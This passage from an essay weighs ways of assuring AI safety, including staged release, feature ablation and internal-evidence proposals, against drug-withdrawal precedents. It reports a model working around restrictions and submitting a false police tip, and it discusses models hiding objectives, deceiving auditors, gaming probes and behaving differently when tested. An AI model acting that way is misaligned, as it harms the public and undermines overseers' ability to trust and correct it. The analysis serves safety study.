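That recognition can be slow. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

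The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. But Anthropic's own safeguards contributed little to that outcome, because the model had access to a live public website and the detector took weeks to produce a response. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This fallback was quick and did not require finding out which part of the model had caused the problem.

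The cost of a delay is easy to estimate. If people use a model u times a day, a share h of uses causes harm, and D days pass between the first harm and an effective response, the number of harmful events is about

u · h · D

With a million uses a day and a harm rate of one in 100,000, a 60-day delay allows 600 harmful events. Releasing the model to only 1% of users would reduce that to six, and responding within two days would reduce it to 20. A developer can therefore compensate for slow detection by keeping the release small, but loses that protection as the release grows.

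### Ablation as withdrawal

Ablation looks like an unusually precise form of withdrawal. The developer replaces x with

x − fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

at every token, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Wherever the feature is inactive, this changes nothing. A patient who gives up a drug loses all its effects at once, whereas a model without one feature keeps most of its abilities.

The harm from ablating a feature may fall heavily on a few users. Suppose the feature from the lease and the bread recipe is active in 2% of conversations, and ablating it reduces the share of satisfactory answers in those conversations from 90% to 80%. The overall share falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a general test, but people drafting leases might find the model much worse. Ablating several features together can do far more harm, as it did when Hoang and colleagues removed nine at once.

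Ablating a feature can fail to remove the harm or can cause a new one, so the developer should test this remedy before release by running both the hazard tests and the ordinary tests on the ablated model. Returning to an earlier model more dependably removes a newly introduced harm, but users lose every improvement made since.

Neither remedy works on copies outside the developer's control. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can keep using the original or train new models from it, much as benfluorex stayed on sale after fenfluramine was withdrawn. Anyone deciding whether to release such a model must therefore assume that the release can't be undone.

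### The fragile-assurance argument

Staged release and monitoring both rely on what a model visibly does. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some claims in laws and official guidelines need evidence beyond visible behaviour. They call a safety claim fragile, though it may still be true, if no independent party can check it under comparable conditions or if the evidence does not justify inferring it.

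They consider behavioural tests sufficient to establish limits on bias, robustness to specified inputs and the presence of a particular ability, but insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model that never had one. The negative likelihood ratio is then 1, so more tests of the same kind add no evidence.

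This is a strong argument against treating good behaviour as proof, but it depends on the model hiding its objective perfectly. In AuditBench, plain chat exposed the planted behaviour in over a third of runs, even though the models had been trained not to confess. So behavioural tests can provide some evidence about hidden properties. We don't know how much they provide about a model that hides better than those in AuditBench.

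Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial of three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations;
- activation patching, which replaces activations at one place in the model with those from another input, to find the parts that a behaviour depends on;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the relevant mechanism came from that training.

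The developer would state a testable claim, for example that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. An outside body would set minimum thresholds in advance. The probe would have to rank a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time, and removing the parts identified by patching would have to shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. A verifier would then repeat the work in a sealed computing environment, without removing the weights, and publish the result, pass or fail. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller patching experiments are currently feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not currently feasible for the largest models.

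The 95% threshold is based on earlier probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Such a probe would be far better at detecting deception than a stethoscope was at detecting harm from fenfluramine, at least for the kinds of deception on which researchers tested it. But training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers can't build one for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Patching is more useful for an unnamed feature, because researchers have to name only the behaviour.

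The proposal is weaker than the diagnosis. Ordinary tests can measure fairly well whether a model refuses to help with weapons, so success there would not show that internal evidence can rule out a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu also cite the 2025 auditing game as a success for interpretability, although access to the training data seems to have mattered more there than the SAE did. They acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce good-looking probes, and that internal evidence might become fragile too. In response, they propose requiring agreement between the three methods, and narrowing the claims that governments demand if the results can't be reproduced.

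### Moderate harms and irreversible ones

For moderate harms, staged release and monitoring may well be enough. If a feature sometimes makes a model give bad cooking advice or misstate a clause in a draft lease, the developer can find out from early users, correct the model and compensate anyone who lost money. Requiring an explanation of every feature before release would delay a useful product to prevent repairable damage. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for many claims of this kind. They also discuss control protocols, which restrict what a model can do so that the risk stays limited even if the model has harmful aims. They regard these protocols as a complement to internal evidence.

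This approach works only if the first incidents are survivable. The European Medicines Agency asks sponsors planning each dose increase to consider how reliably they can detect an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible. If a model helped someone start an epidemic even once, withdrawing it promptly would be too late. A first stage without incidents would also be weak evidence of safety if the model recognised the small release as a test and behaved differently later.

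People can sometimes learn from warning signs instead of disasters. Cardiologists can reject a drug that lengthens the QT interval before anyone has a fatal arrhythmia, and heart scans can reveal valve damage before a patient feels ill. The false police tip could be a similar warning, since a model that gets around a restriction when doing so is harmless might also do it when it is dangerous. But cardiologists know how QT and arrhythmia are connected, whereas no one knows which small incident, if any, would come before a large one for an unnamed feature.

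The decision therefore has to depend on the worst harm the model could do in a particular use. A developer could reasonably accept the feature from the lease and the bread recipe if a lawyer reads the model's drafts before anyone signs them. If the same model could transfer a client's money without approval, the developer would need much stronger evidence about the feature or a limit on the size of the transfers.
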